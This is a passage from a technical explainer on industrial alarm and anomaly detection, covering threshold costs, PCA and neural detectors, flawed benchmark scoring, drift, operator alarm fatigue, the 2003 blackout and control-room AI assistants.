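If one in ten false alarms has a cause that triggers both checks, most of the improvement in positive predictive value from adding the second check disappears. This can happen even when the checks use separate hardware. For example, if a routine change of pump raises the pressure and lowers the flow, both checks will falsely indicate a blockage every time.

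The rule only examines alerts, so it cannot recover an event that the detector missed. If the two instead ran in parallel, with either able to alert the operator, and their misses were independent, they would together miss only 0.05% of events (0.01 × 0.05) but raise about 43 false alarms a day. If the rule also misses the 1% of blockages that the detector misses, however, the pair still misses 1%, which is twenty times as many.

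### Setting the threshold by cost

*Measuring Intrusion Detection Capability* gives the example of a detector with two settings. The first has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10%, and the second has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 20%. Which is better depends on how common dangerous cases are and how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm. The second setting catches an extra tenth of the dangerous cases but raises false alarms in an extra tenth of the normal ones. If half of all cases are dangerous, the second setting is better whenever a miss does more harm than a false alarm. If one in 10,000 is dangerous, each extra hit comes with 9,999 extra false alarms on average, so the second setting is better only if a miss does more than 9,999 times as much harm as a false alarm.

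The same reasoning works for a single reading. Its likelihood ratio is the number of times more probable that reading is in danger than in normal running. Multiplying the ratio by the prior odds, p/(1 − p), gives the odds of danger once the reading is known. An alert is worthwhile when the expected cost of staying silent is greater than the expected cost of a false alarm, which means when:

likelihood ratio > ((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

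If one minute in 10,000 is dangerous and a miss costs 1,000 times as much as a false alarm, the right-hand side is 9,999 × 1/1,000, or about 10. In the tank, a reading becomes ten times more probable under a blockage at 6.36 bar, so the threshold belongs there. Other cost ratios give other thresholds for the same detector:

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Likelihood ratio needed | Threshold | False alarms a day | Events missed | Share of alerts that are true |
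|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 6.43 bar | 0.7 | 9% | 17% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 6.36 bar | 3.4 | 3.4% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 6.30 bar | 14.4 | 1% | 1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 6.24 bar | 48 | 0.2% | 0.3% |

The original setting, with 14 false alarms a day, is therefore the right one if a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm. At that ratio, an alert is worth acting on even when it is 99% likely to be false. The second check removes 14.1 false alarms a day but also loses 0.0071 true alerts a day, so it is worth having only if a miss is less than about 2,000 times as bad as a false alarm.

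Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, used this approach to answer Axelsson. They judge detectors by expected cost and reject the use of a required false-alarm level. Their base rate comes from a 1998 test that simulated an Air Force base's network, with 43 intrusion attempts among 660,000 sessions in a day. For a detector resembling one from that test, and with misses 500 times as costly as false alarms, the setting with the lowest expected cost catches 72% of intrusions and produces about 31 true alerts and 99 false ones a day. The strictest setting would produce 26 true and 13 false, which meets Axelsson's standard much better, but its expected cost is about 40% higher.

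In the same analysis, responding to an alert from either of two independent detectors of this kind cuts the expected cost to less than a third of the cost with a single detector. Requiring both to agree would cost more than using one alone. Agreement becomes the better rule only when intrusions are much rarer, at fewer than about one session in four million.

The arithmetic in this reply is sound, but the reply assumes that every false alarm does the same harm and that the hundredth alert of the day gets as careful a response as the first. Axelsson worried that people stop taking alerts seriously when most are false.

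### The detector and the operator as one system

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled an automated monitor and a person who observe the same process through separate noisy channels whose errors partly coincide. When the monitor raises an alert, the person examines the data and confirms or rejects it. Sorkin and Woods showed that the threshold designers usually choose, which gives the monitor alone its best balance of detections and false alarms, is not the best one for the pair, because the joint result depends heavily on how the person divides their attention and how much other work they have.

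The best threshold for a detector alone can work badly once staff have to investigate its alerts. Suppose each alert from the tank's detector takes half an hour to investigate and the staff can spare two hours a day, so they investigate up to four alerts and drop the rest. If a miss is as bad as 10,000 false alarms, the best threshold for the detector alone is 6.30 bar, which produces 14.5 alerts a day. The staff examine just over a quarter of them, and the detector and staff together catch about 27% of blockages. At 6.36 bar the detector alone misses more blockages, but the staff have time for all 3.6 of its daily alerts, and together they can catch nearly 97%.

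Sometimes the threshold should be lowered instead. An operator with time and a second source of information can discard false alarms, but may never notice a danger that raised no alert. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, found some support for this in two experiments with student pilots, who did a tracking task while an unreliable alert warned of other aircraft on a collision course. One threshold gave 10 misses and 10 false alarms, and a lower one gave 4 misses and 16 false alarms. With the lower threshold, pilots were less inclined to comply with alerts, but they judged conflicts more accurately and did better at the tracking task. However, 46 of the 80 aircraft in each run were real conflicts, so the experiments provide little evidence about dangers that arise once in 10,000 minutes.

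There is also a ceiling on what the pair can achieve. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, calculated the most that a user can gain from a yes-or-no alert, and found that the combination often adds little to what the better of the two could do alone. Their approximation, for an alert threshold that suits the pair, is:

d′ of the pair ≈ √(d′ of user² + d′ of alert² − 0.3 × d′ of user × d′ of alert)

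An operator with a d′ of 1 and a detector with a d′ of 2 can together reach a d′ of about 2.1, only slightly better than the detector alone. If both have a d′ of 2, they can reach 2.6. *Leaving money on the table* (2025) tested 127 participants with and without a diagnostic aid and reported that people usually fall short of the best possible result.

### Base rates and costs that nobody has measured

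For rare accidents, engineers seldom know either of the numbers that the cost formula needs. If a plant has gone 20 years without a particular accident, that record is statistically compatible with a rate of one every 10,000 years or one every seven. Good responses make the record harder to interpret. If an operator closes a valve after an alert and nothing happens, it may be impossible to tell whether the alert was false or the operator prevented an accident. The base rate is also higher during a start-up or a storm than on a quiet night.

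The detector's sensitivity is uncertain for the same reason. Engineers would need about 300 independent real events with no misses to show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1% of events. They therefore have to rely on simulated faults and on test data in which dangerous events are far more common than in real use. Erbacher mentions an intrusion data set in which 40% of the cases were attacks. On data like that, 98.5% of the alerts from the tank's detector would be true, compared with 1% in use.

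Costs are no easier to estimate. A missed blockage might end in a small leak or an explosion, and the rare worst case can account for most of the average cost. A false alarm may take a few minutes of an operator's time, or halt production for hours if it triggers a trip. Ulvila and Gaffney note that companies are reluctant to share cost figures, and advise each organisation to work through the consequences of its own errors. Letting users set the threshold is unlikely to solve the problem. *The Intricacies of User Adjustments of Alerting Thresholds* (2017) concludes that users often cannot identify the best setting, partly because the information they would need is hard to collect.

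Some decisions stay the same despite large errors in these numbers. At any base rate between about one in 15 million and one in 140, responding to alerts from Ulvila and Gaffney's single detector is better than either ignoring them all or treating every session as an attack. The exact threshold is more sensitive. In the tank, a tenfold error in either the base rate or the cost ratio moves the threshold by only about 0.06 bar, but that raises or lowers the number of false alarms by a factor of three to five.

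## Learned detectors and the rules that filter their alerts

Engineers can write fixed rules for suspicious combinations of readings, such as a high pump current with a low flow, but a plant with 42 measurements has 861 pairs to consider. A learned detector covers all the combinations at once. Engineers build and run one in four steps:

1. Collect readings from a period of normal running and fit a model to them.
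2. Use the model to calculate what each new set of readings should be, given the preceding readings or the other sensors.
3. Combine the differences between the calculated and actual readings into a single number, the anomaly score.
4. Raise an alert if the score passes a threshold.

The last step is normally a fixed rule like the tank's alarm at 8 bar, but applied to a calculated score instead of a pressure. Someone still has to choose the threshold, and the base rate still determines how many of the alerts are true.

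### Principal component monitoring

The classic method, principal component analysis (PCA), entered process monitoring by the early 1990s, and plants still use it. It works because readings in a plant move together. When a pump works harder, its current, flow and outlet pressure all rise, so three readings carry little more information than one. PCA finds the combinations of readings, called components, along which normal data vary most. The model keeps only the few that account for most of the variation.

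To check a new set of readings, the software first standardises each one by subtracting its normal average and dividing by its standard deviation, which gives z. It then calculates the position t along each component that the model kept, and works back from those positions to a reconstructed value, ẑ, for every sensor. Two statistics follow:

T² = t₁²/λ₁ + t₂²/λ₂ + … + tₖ²/λₖ

SPE = (z₁ − ẑ₁)² + (z₂ − ẑ₂)² + … + (zₙ − ẑₙ)²

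Here λ is the variance of each component in the normal data. T² measures how far the plant has moved from its average along its usual patterns. SPE, the squared prediction error, measures how far the readings depart from those patterns. A high T² with a low SPE suggests that the plant is running unusually hard but its readings still relate to each other as usual. A high SPE suggests that one of those relationships has changed, for instance because a sensor has failed or a pipe is leaking.

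Suppose the pump's current averages 40 amperes with a standard deviation of 2, its flow averages 100 tonnes an hour with a standard deviation of 5, and the two have a correlation of 0.95. Limits at three standard deviations would be 34 to 46 amperes and 85 to 115 tonnes an hour. PCA finds two components, and the model keeps the one with the larger variance. The readings rise and fall together in that component, which has a variance of 1.95, and move in opposite directions in the other, which has a variance of 0.05.

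Liquid then starts leaking out between the pump and the flow meter. The current rises to 44 amperes and the measured flow falls to 90 tonnes an hour. Each reading is two standard deviations from its average, so neither sets off an alarm:

t₁ = (2 − 2)/√2 = 0, so T² = 0

SPE = 2² + (−2)² = 8

The leak's SPE is 24 times the limit of 0.33, which only 1% of readings would exceed in normal running. If the current had risen to 44 amperes and the flow to 110 tonnes an hour, SPE would be zero and T² would be 4.1, below its own 1% limit of 6.6. The detector would correctly raise no alert, because the pump would just be working harder.

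The monitor in *OperAItor*, the simulated chemical process run with AI agents, does the same with 42 inputs. Eight of them are the outputs of the control loops, included because a loop can adjust its output to hold a reading steady, which hides a fault from any limit on that reading. The model keeps 23 components, which account for 95.6% of the variation in about 25 hours of simulated normal operation. Standard theory would put the 1% limit for T² at 42.1, but it assumes normally distributed data, and the training data included ordinary disturbances. The limit that fitted those data was 67.9, so using the theoretical limit would have caused more false alarms than planned.

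### Neural forecasters and autoencoders

PCA can represent only linear relationships and, in its basic form, compares readings from a single moment. Neural networks remove both restrictions. In the autoencoder described in *Product-Aware Deep Autoencoders for Robust Process Monitoring in Multi-Product Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), an encoder compresses the readings x into a much shorter code, z = E(x), and a decoder estimates the readings from that code, x̂ = D(z). The code is too short to hold every reading separately, so the network can estimate them accurately only by using the regularities of normal operation. Its estimates are worse for readings that break those regularities, and the error is used as the anomaly score.

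A forecasting detector predicts the next readings from a window of recent ones, then scores the difference between the predicted and actual readings. It can flag a valve that opens too slowly, even if every position the valve passes through is normal. Many forecasting detectors use a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which carries information from one time step to the next.

These models also need an alarm limit. *Comparative Performance of Machine Learning Architectures for Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (Ammar Khodja, Voisin and colleagues, 2026) sets it at the average error on fault-free data plus three standard deviations. The network in *Graph Autoencoder for Process Monitoring* (2026) models the connections between sensors, but the software still calculates T² and SPE and compares them with control limits. A better network can separate faults from normal running more clearly, but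 engineers still have to decide how many false alarms to accept.

### How learned detectors compare with simple ones

Ammar Khodja and colleagues tested five detectors on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that researchers have used as a benchmark since 1993. Simple limits at three standard deviations on each sensor were more accurate than a version of PCA on all 17 faults listed, and more accurate than an autoencoder on 16. A set of linear regressions, each predicting one sensor from all the others, came first or joint first on 12 faults, and an LSTM came first on the other five.

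The simple limits may have succeeded largely because of how the test was set up. In the usual files for this benchmark, the fault begins after 160 of 960 samples, so a detector that alerted continuously would be right 83% of the time. The simple limits scored between 41% and 87%. With 53 sensors, such limits also produce frequent false alarms. If the sensors were independent, 13% of normal samples would have at least one reading outside the limits. These false alarms barely reduce accuracy in a file that consists mostly of faults, but they would make the limits useless in a control room.

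*Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* avoids this problem by fixing the false-positive rate at 0.1%, or about three false alarms a day. It compares 11 detectors on the Tennessee Eastman simulator and on data recorded at a liquid-sodium test facility. On the simulator, the best neural detector flagged at least 89% of the disturbed samples for two of seven disturbances. On the facility data, neither neural detector flagged more than 12% for any of the nine disturbances. The best of four older statistical methods, including PCA, flagged essentially all the disturbed samples for seven of the nine.

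Ordinary limit alarms did worse. They never gave a false alarm, but in at least half of the disturbances they could have caught, they flagged nothing until the disturbance reached the highest of four severity levels. So multivariate monitoring was worth having, though not the neural version. The comparison somewhat favours the older methods, since there were four of them against two networks, and nobody tuned the networks' settings. The facility was also in steady operation almost throughout. The paper predicts that the ranking would reverse in a plant that often starts up, shuts down or changes product, where "normal" is harder to describe with a fixed linear model.

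Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tennessee Eastman*, also found a gap between simulators and real plants. They ran 30 methods, 26 of them deep-learning models, on data from two pilot-scale distillation processes. Average scores were far below those that researchers usually report for the Tennessee Eastman simulator, and no method was consistently best. Researchers rely on simulators partly because companies rarely publish their process data. Wagner, Hartung and colleagues (2025), in *NoBOOM*, released what they describe as the first collection of real chemical-process data for testing such methods, including data from a running process at the chemical company BASF.

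Research on water systems relies heavily on two testbeds in Singapore, SWaT for treatment and WADI for distribution, whose own operators attacked them to create test data. Studies usually report the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with positive predictive value and reaches 100% only if both do. Zhong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm in Time Series Anomaly Detection*, found these scores:

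| Detector | SWaT (F1, %) | WADI (F1, %) |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 7.9 | 3.2 |
| PCA | 34.8 | 32.8 |
| Autoencoder | 31.4 | 24.4 |
| Convolutional neural network | 41.6 | 28.9 |

All three models performed far better than chance, but none performed well. If sensitivity and positive predictive value were equal, an F1 of 41.6% would mean that the network missed 58% of the abnormal samples and that 58% of the samples it flagged were normal. PCA outperformed the autoencoder on both systems and the convolutional network on one.

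*CAAD* (2026) introduces a detector that models cause and effect between sensors. The paper reports an F1 of 95% for it on SWaT, compared with 26% for PCA and at most 32% for the other methods tested. A lead this large, in a test run by the detector's own developers, needs independent replication before a plant relies on it.

PCA can also fail outright. *High-Dimensional Statistical Process Control via Manifold Fitting and Learning* (2025) describes a test on ten copies of the Tennessee Eastman simulator running side by side, with a fault in only one. PCA missed every fault, while methods that allow for curved relationships between the readings did not. The choice of model therefore matters in some plants, and an engineer can find out whether it matters in a particular plant only by testing a simple baseline alongside the complex model on that plant's data.

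Zhong and colleagues found a larger gain by training a small network on records in which people had marked past incidents, instead of on normal data alone. Its average score across five datasets was 39% higher than the average for models trained only on normal data. Plants that keep incident logs may already have the data such a model needs. But there is less reason to expect a model trained to recognise past incidents to detect new kinds, and detecting new kinds is one of the main reasons to install a learned detector.

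### How point adjustment makes random alerts look good

For years, many published scores were much too high because of point adjustment, a scoring convention that Xu and colleagues introduced in 2018. If a detector flags any moment during an abnormal event, the scorer counts every moment of the event as detected. This is reasonable in that one alert may be enough for an operator, but it also gives a detector a lot of credit for a single chance alert during a long event.

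Take a week of readings, one a minute, or about 10,000 in all, with one abnormal event lasting 400 minutes. A detector that alerts at random in 1% of minutes produces about four alerts during the event and 96 outside it:

Without point adjustment: sensitivity 4/400 = 1%, positive predictive value 4/100 = 4%, F1 ≈ 2%

With point adjustment: sensitivity 400/400 = 100%, positive predictive value 400/496 ≈ 81%, F1 ≈ 89%

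Random alerts have a 98% chance of hitting the event at least once. Kim and colleagues exposed this problem in 2022, and Lyu (2026) reproduced it in *Did We Actually Fix It?* with random scores that reached an F1 of 89%.

The convention can also hide real differences between detectors. *Revisiting OmniAnomaly for Anomaly Detection* (Alves, Martins and colleagues, 2026) compared OmniAnomaly, a well-known neural detector, with PCA and with a plain average of all the sensors, using data from 28 computer servers rather than an industrial plant.

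| Detector | F1 with point adjustment | F1 without |
|---|---|---|
| OmniAnomaly | 93% | 31% |
| PCA | 93% | 49% |
| Plain average | 89% | 41% |

Even these scores come from the best possible threshold, which the researchers found using the test labels. When they set the threshold from the training data, as a real plant would have to, the unadjusted F1 fell to 19% for OmniAnomaly and 25% for PCA.

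Point adjustment also ignores timing. In an example from *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* (2025), one detector alerts at the start of an event and another several steps later, yet both get the maximum sensitivity score. For a tank with ten minutes between alarm and trip, an alert in the ninth minute is nearly useless. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) describes a stricter variant that counts an event as detected only if an alert comes within a set time of its start. This suits a control room better, provided the limit reflects how long the operator has to respond.

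Researchers have since adopted several replacement measures. Lyu tested them on 250 data series and found that none rewarded a single random detector the way point adjustment did. Some became unreliable when a researcher tried several random detectors and reported only the best. On one measure, the best of three random detectors came within 10% of the leading real detector's score on a quarter of the series. Measures that combine sensitivity and positive predictive value across all thresholds were much less affected. A plant comparing products can avoid most of these difficulties by asking suppliers for three numbers: false alerts per day, the share of events detected, and the time from each event's start to its detection.

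### Fixed rules between the model and the operator

Plants can reduce false alerts by applying fixed rules to the model's alerts before they reach the operator's screen. These rules discard, group or rank alerts, and are largely the same ones that filter ordinary alarms.

| Rule applied to the model's alerts | What it achieves | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Discard an alert unless three scores in a row exceed the limit | Removes brief noise | A short event, or one whose score keeps dipping below the limit |
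| Discard alerts during a planned start-up | Removes alerts about conditions absent from the training data | Any fault during the start-up |
| Group alerts that point to the same sensor | Shows one fault once | A second fault that affects the same sensor |
| Rank alerts by how soon a reading will reach its limit | Puts urgent cases first | A stuck sensor, whose reading isn't moving towards any limit |

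*OperAItor* uses the three-in-a-row rule, so with a sample every half minute, confirmation takes at least a minute after the first high score. *OperAItor* also estimates how soon a reading will reach its limit by dividing the remaining distance by the current rate of change. It presents this estimate as a rough indicator, not a validated forecast.

Checking a model's alert against independent physical evidence is safer than passing it on only if at least one reading has crossed its own limit. The limit rule would remove a large share of the false alerts, but it would also discard the alerts that justify having the model, which are those raised while every reading is within its limit. The alert about the leaking pump was one of these. A rule using physical evidence could compare the pump's current with the level in the vessel it is filling, which should rise more slowly than usual if the pump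 is leaking. As with any two-stage check, the gain depends on the two sources not sharing a fault.

In *OperAItor*'s initial set-up, the AI agents consider a response only when the PCA monitor has confirmed a fault. An ordinary alarm or a pump-trip signal does not start that process on its own, although the agents take both into account once it has begun. In a real plant, this arrangement would make the response to a simple, well-understood signal depend on a statistical model. Existing alarms should therefore reach the operator directly, whatever the model's score.

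Some events produce no alert to filter. One disturbance in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* replaced live readings with a recording of earlier, normal ones. All the detectors ranked at the 0.1% alarm budget missed it, on both the simulator and the real facility, because the readings were genuine and only their timing was wrong.

After an incident, engineers need a record of each discarded alert and the rule that removed it. Otherwise, they can't tell whether the model missed the problem or flagged it and a badly chosen rule removed the alert.

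### Drift

A learned detector compares the plant with its training data, so it becomes less accurate as equipment wears, technicians recalibrate instruments, and managers switch to a different raw material. CISA and its partners list this problem, known as model drift, among the main risks of AI in industrial control.

Suppose technicians recalibrate the pump's flow meter so that it reads 5 tonnes an hour lower. This shift is one standard deviation, too small to bring the flow near its limit of 85. But the readings no longer fit the relationship between current and flow that the detector learned, so the share of normal readings above the SPE limit rises from 1% to about 72%. Even a shift half as large would raise it to 16%. The detector is this sensitive to small changes because current and flow are tightly related, which is also why it can detect a leak.

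Retraining the model on recent data stops these false alerts, but if a leak grows slowly enough, each round of retraining teaches the model to treat a little more of it as normal. Someone therefore has to confirm that the plant was healthy when the new data was collected, and then test the detector again. The choice of that period also affects results. In a case study of a single detector, *Where Does Detection Fail?* (2026) reports that the same kind of change to a model lowered its average precision (positive predictive value averaged over many thresholds) from 0.573 to 0.452 with one choice of normal reference, and raised it to 0.593 with another.

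Some plants have no single normal state. *Product-Aware Deep Autoencoders* presents an autoencoder for plants that make several products, where readings that are normal for one product may signal a fault in another. Ammar Khodja and colleagues point out that staff at their institute's pilot plants often change the settings deliberately. A detector there would have to distinguish experiments from faults, usually without labelled examples of either. Connecting it to the record of operators' commands would help, but an operator's mistaken command would then look legitimate.

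### Whether explanations help operators judge an alert

An anomaly score by itself doesn't show how much each sensor contributed to it. The usual remedy is feature attribution, which divides the score among the sensors. This is simple for PCA, because each sensor's share of SPE is its own squared error, (z − ẑ)². Similar calculations exist for neural networks.

In the pump example, the current and the flow each contribute 4 to the total of 8. This tells the operator which pump to look at, which is much more useful than the score alone. But the attribution cannot distinguish a leak from a faulty flow meter or a failing motor, because any of them could produce the same two errors. Control loops can also make the attribution misleading. When Ammar Khodja and colleagues simulated a change in the temperature of a reactor's cooling water, the attribution was highest for the flow of cooling water,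 which the control system adjusts to compensate. An operator who assumed that the largest contribution was the cause would inspect a valve that was working properly.

*From Graphs to Gradients* (2026) and similar work try to trace how a fault spreads. The paper uses an attack on SWaT in which a false low reading makes the controller keep filling a tank until it overflows. Its method identifies the variables most involved, but working out which variables affected which others still takes knowledge of the control logic. An experienced operator has that knowledge but may have little time to apply it.

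A convincing explanation can also accompany a wrong alert. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) presents a detector that shows which sensors influenced its output. For one attack on SWaT, the alert involved related valves and flow meters in the right part of the plant, but the researchers classed it as a false positive because its timing did not match the attack. Another alert came 38 minutes after the attack. The researchers could recognise these errors because they had a timetable of the attacks, whereas an operator would have had only the alert and its plausible explanation.

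These studies test whether an attribution fits a known fault, not whether it helps an operator, and the researchers interpreted the results themselves. A direct test would give operators a mix of true and false alerts, show explanations to half of them, and measure how often and how quickly each half judged the alerts correctly. The false alerts would need explanations as plausible as the true ones, since the danger is that an explanation persuades people without informing them. Until such results are available, the case for attributions is that they shorten the search for a fault, because this work does not establish that they help an operator decide whether there is one.

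### Language-model assistants in the control room

A language model added on top of the detector can turn scores, trends and alarms into a written account of what may be wrong. In *OperAItor*, the model receives the T² and SPE values, the sensors that contributed most, the active alarms, the pump states and the estimated time to each limit. It must choose among faults in a fixed catalogue, give the evidence for and against each, and suggest checks that would tell them apart. This gives an operator something to verify, which a confident one-line diagnosis does not. The catalogue prevents the model from inventing a fault, but it also excludes any real fault that nobody has listed.

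CISA and its partners note that language models, unlike fixed rules, can give different answers to the same input because developers usually build in some randomness. Two operators asking the same question about the same alarm could therefore receive different diagnoses. *OperAItor* reduced this variation in the models it ran locally by setting their randomness to zero.

Suppliers have begun to sell such assistants for control rooms, which are closer to the process than the office networks where language models have mostly been used. Honeywell released its Experion Operations Assistant in April 2026. According to Automation World's *Honeywell Releases AI Industrial Operations Technology* (2026), it combines a site's historical data with live readings from Honeywell's control system and uses language models to warn operators of developing problems. Honeywell claims, without published data,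 that in pilots at the oil companies Chevron and TotalEnergies the assistant's predictions came on average 5 to 10 minutes before an alarm would have sounded.

If the figure is accurate, the benefit could be large. In the tank whose pressure rises by 0.2 bar a minute, the operator has ten minutes between the alarm and the trip, and an extra 5 to 10 minutes would give them 15 to 20. But the figure is an average, and there may have been no warning in many cases. The claim also omits how many predictions were false and how many alarms were not predicted. The false predictions matter because an assistant that constantly predicted trouble would give early warning of every alarm.

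The claim has no baseline either. In a slow pressure rise from 6 bar, a fixed rule that measured the trend for two minutes and projected it forward would predict the 8-bar alarm eight minutes ahead, though noise would sometimes trigger false alerts. A fair trial would compare the assistant with such a rule on the same plant, at the same number of false alerts a day. In a sudden rise of 2 bar a minute, the pressure goes from 6 bar to the alarm in one minute, so a longer warning is possible only if some other reading changes first. A learned model could be useful for finding such early signs.

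OPT/NET, a Dutch company, makes broader claims for its monitoring software, which serves telecoms networks among other infrastructure. In IO+'s *OPT/NET uses AI to protect the infrastructure society depends on* (2026), its co-founder describes a layered system of learned detectors, language models and field-specific algorithms. He says it identifies both known and previously unseen anomalies within seconds, while operators keep responsibility for decisions. He gives no rate of false alerts, which is the number a buyer most needs for a system meant to relieve operators who already have too many alerts.

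## How operators respond to alarms and AI advice

A warning helps only if the operator responds to it correctly. That takes five steps, and each has its own ways of failing.

| Step | What it takes | What makes it fail |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Seeing or hearing the alarm | A flood of other alarms; an alarm system that has stopped working |
| Understand | Working out what is wrong | A display that shows a false state; several faults that raise the same alarm |
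| Choose | Deciding on a response | Reluctance to stop production; a wrong diagnosis |
| Act | Authority, skill and working equipment | A jammed valve; lack of practice; waiting for permission |
| Check | Seeing whether the process recovers | Moving on to the next alarm; assuming that the fix worked |

At Buncefield, staff never got past the first step, because the gauge was stuck and its alarms never sounded. The Texaco operators at Milford Haven noticed more alarms than they could use, but misunderstood the plant because the control system showed a shut valve as open. Similarly, at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, a relief valve stuck open, but a panel light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. The operators misread the state of the reactor and cut back the emergency cooling water it needed. At the Shandong power station, the operators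 understood the alarm but chose the wrong response and were slow to check the result.

If an operator got each of the five steps right 98% of the time, and the errors were independent, all five would go right about 90% of the time (0.98⁵). HSE assumes a failure rate of one in ten for a well-designed alarm, so each step can fail only about 2% of the time. In HSE's best case, one failure in a hundred, each step can fail only 0.2% of the time.

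### Compliance and reliance

An alarm system affects its operator even when it is silent. Joachim Meyer's *Conceptual Issues in the Study of Dynamic Hazard Warnings* (2004) distinguishes two forms of trust in an alarm. Compliance means acting as if there is danger when the alarm sounds, as when an operator drops other work to look at the tank at every alert. Reliance means acting as if there is no danger when the alarm is silent, as when an operator does paperwork for three hours without glancing at the pressure.

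In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2007), Dixon, Wickens and McCarley had 32 students do a tracking task while an imperfect aid helped them monitor a system. False alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, and harmed overall performance more than misses, which seemed to affect only reliance. The effect of misses was expected, because an operator who has been caught out by a miss starts watching the raw readings, which takes time away from other work. False alarms would be expected to reduce only compliance. A likely reason they also reduced reliance is that people see every false alarm, and when a system is visibly wrong so often, they stop trusting its silence too.

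The two forms of trust become even more unequal when dangers are rare. The operator learns not to comply from the tank detector's 14 or so false alarms a day, while the detector stays silent during a blockage only about once in two years. Almost every silent minute would still be safe if someone disconnected the detector, so experience gives an operator almost no way to tell a good detector from one that doesn't work.

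### Alarm fatigue

Most measurements of lost compliance come from hospitals, where staff exposed to many needless alarms become slower or less likely to respond, an effect known as alarm fatigue. In a 2014 study of intensive care units at a San Francisco hospital, Drew and colleagues recorded over 2.5 million alarms from 461 patients in 31 days. They examined 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms and found that 89% were false.

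Bonafide and colleagues filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for a study published in 2015. Of the alarms about patients' condition, 87% in intensive care and 99% on the ordinary ward needed no action. Nurses took longer to respond to an alarm when they had received more of these non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours. Hectic shifts could bring more alarms and also leave nurses less time to answer them, so the link may not be entirely causal. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, received reports of 98 alarm-related incidents between January 2009 and June 2012, and 80 of them ended in death.

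The term "alarm fatigue" is slightly misleading, because responding slowly can be sensible. If 99 alarms in 100 need no action, a nurse who left a patient to answer every one would also do harm. Telling staff to be more vigilant is therefore unlikely to help much.

False alarms do not always have this effect. Wickens, Rice and colleagues analysed 495 alerts about aircraft on conflicting courses in *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (2009), and 45% of the alerts were false. Control centres with more false alerts also had more alerts that got no response, but the researchers found no evidence that controllers there ignored true alerts or reacted to them later. Controllers often redirected an aircraft before the alert sounded. They could judge the danger for themselves from a radar picture, whereas a nurse in a corridor has only the sound of the alarm.

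### The 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario. A joint US–Canadian task force traced its start to the Ohio utility FirstEnergy. At 14:14, the alarm software in FirstEnergy's control room stalled. The screens went on showing readings, but no new alarms appeared, and the operators received no warning that the software had failed.

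At 14:32 a neighbouring utility rang FirstEnergy to ask about a high-voltage line that had tripped and reconnected. FirstEnergy's operators had received no alarm about it and did not follow up. The server running the alarm software failed at 14:41, and its backup failed at 14:54. Automatic pages alerted the computer staff to these failures. They restarted the server at 15:08 and believed they had solved the problem. No alarms were reaching the operators, but the computer staff did not check with them.

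Between 15:05 and 15:41, three major lines sagged into overgrown trees and tripped. Further calls came in about odd voltages and lost lines. The operators and computer staff did not discuss the missing alarms until about 15:42. Another major line tripped just before 16:06, and the failure spread across the region within minutes. The task force concluded that cutting off about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before that last trip might have prevented the wider blackout.

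The operators had the authority to do this, and more than an hour to realise that they might need to. But they took a quiet alarm screen to mean a healthy grid, so they gave it more weight than the phone calls that contradicted it. The alarm failure was one of several causes. FirstEnergy had not trimmed the trees, and the regional coordinator's software for estimating the state of the grid was out of service for much of the afternoon.

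A simple fixed rule would have detected that the alarm system had gone silent. The system can send itself a test alarm every minute, and a separate device can sound if the test doesn't arrive. The same rule applies to a learned detector, whose operator is even less able to guess when it should have raised an alert.

### The formaldehyde-plant experiments

Accidents show how a response can fail, but not whether better alarms or AI advice would have helped. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) tested both on a simulator of a plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. The 92 participants were mostly master's students in chemical engineering, with an average age of 25. The researchers divided them into four groups of 23 and analysed results from 87 of them. The first group had unfiltered alarms and paper procedures. The second had prioritised alarms, the third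 also had on-screen procedures, and the fourth had AI support as well.

The AI detected faults, warned of their consequences and proposed a short list of steps suited to the plant's current state. The participants carried out the steps themselves. Everyone faced three scenarios:

- **Pressure control:** the automatic control of a tank's pressure failed, and the operator had to adjust the flow of nitrogen by hand.
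- **Nitrogen supply:** the main supply failed, and the operator had to switch to a slow-starting backup while regulating the pump to maintain pressure.
- **Alarm flood:** a cooling fault threatened to overheat the reactor and set off a burst of alarms. Only a worker in the field could repair it, so the operator had to keep the reactor under control for 18 minutes.

Prioritised alarms lowered the error rate in the alarm flood (p = 0.034). If prioritising had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise 3.4% of the time. Prioritising made little difference elsewhere, except that there were fewer alarms in the pressure scenario. The result is encouraging but needs repeating, because Amazu and colleagues list 31 statistical tests between these two groups, and one or two would probably fall below 0.05 by chance.

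The paper also reports that the group with prioritised alarms had longer response times in the flood (p = 0.002), and treats this as a drawback. But it defines response time in this scenario as the time of the operator's last action before the temperature spiked, and elsewhere calls it survival time. A longer time may therefore mean that operators delayed the overheating longer. The time to the first corrective action did not differ significantly (p = 0.64).

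Moving procedures from paper to the screen sped up responses in the pressure scenario but did not significantly change the error rate in any of the three scenarios.

AI support made operators much faster in the two easier scenarios tested in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024). The average time to the first corrective action fell from 276 to 107 seconds in the pressure scenario and from 267 to 63 seconds in the nitrogen scenario. In the alarm flood, it fell from 190 to 117 seconds, but this difference was not statistically significant.

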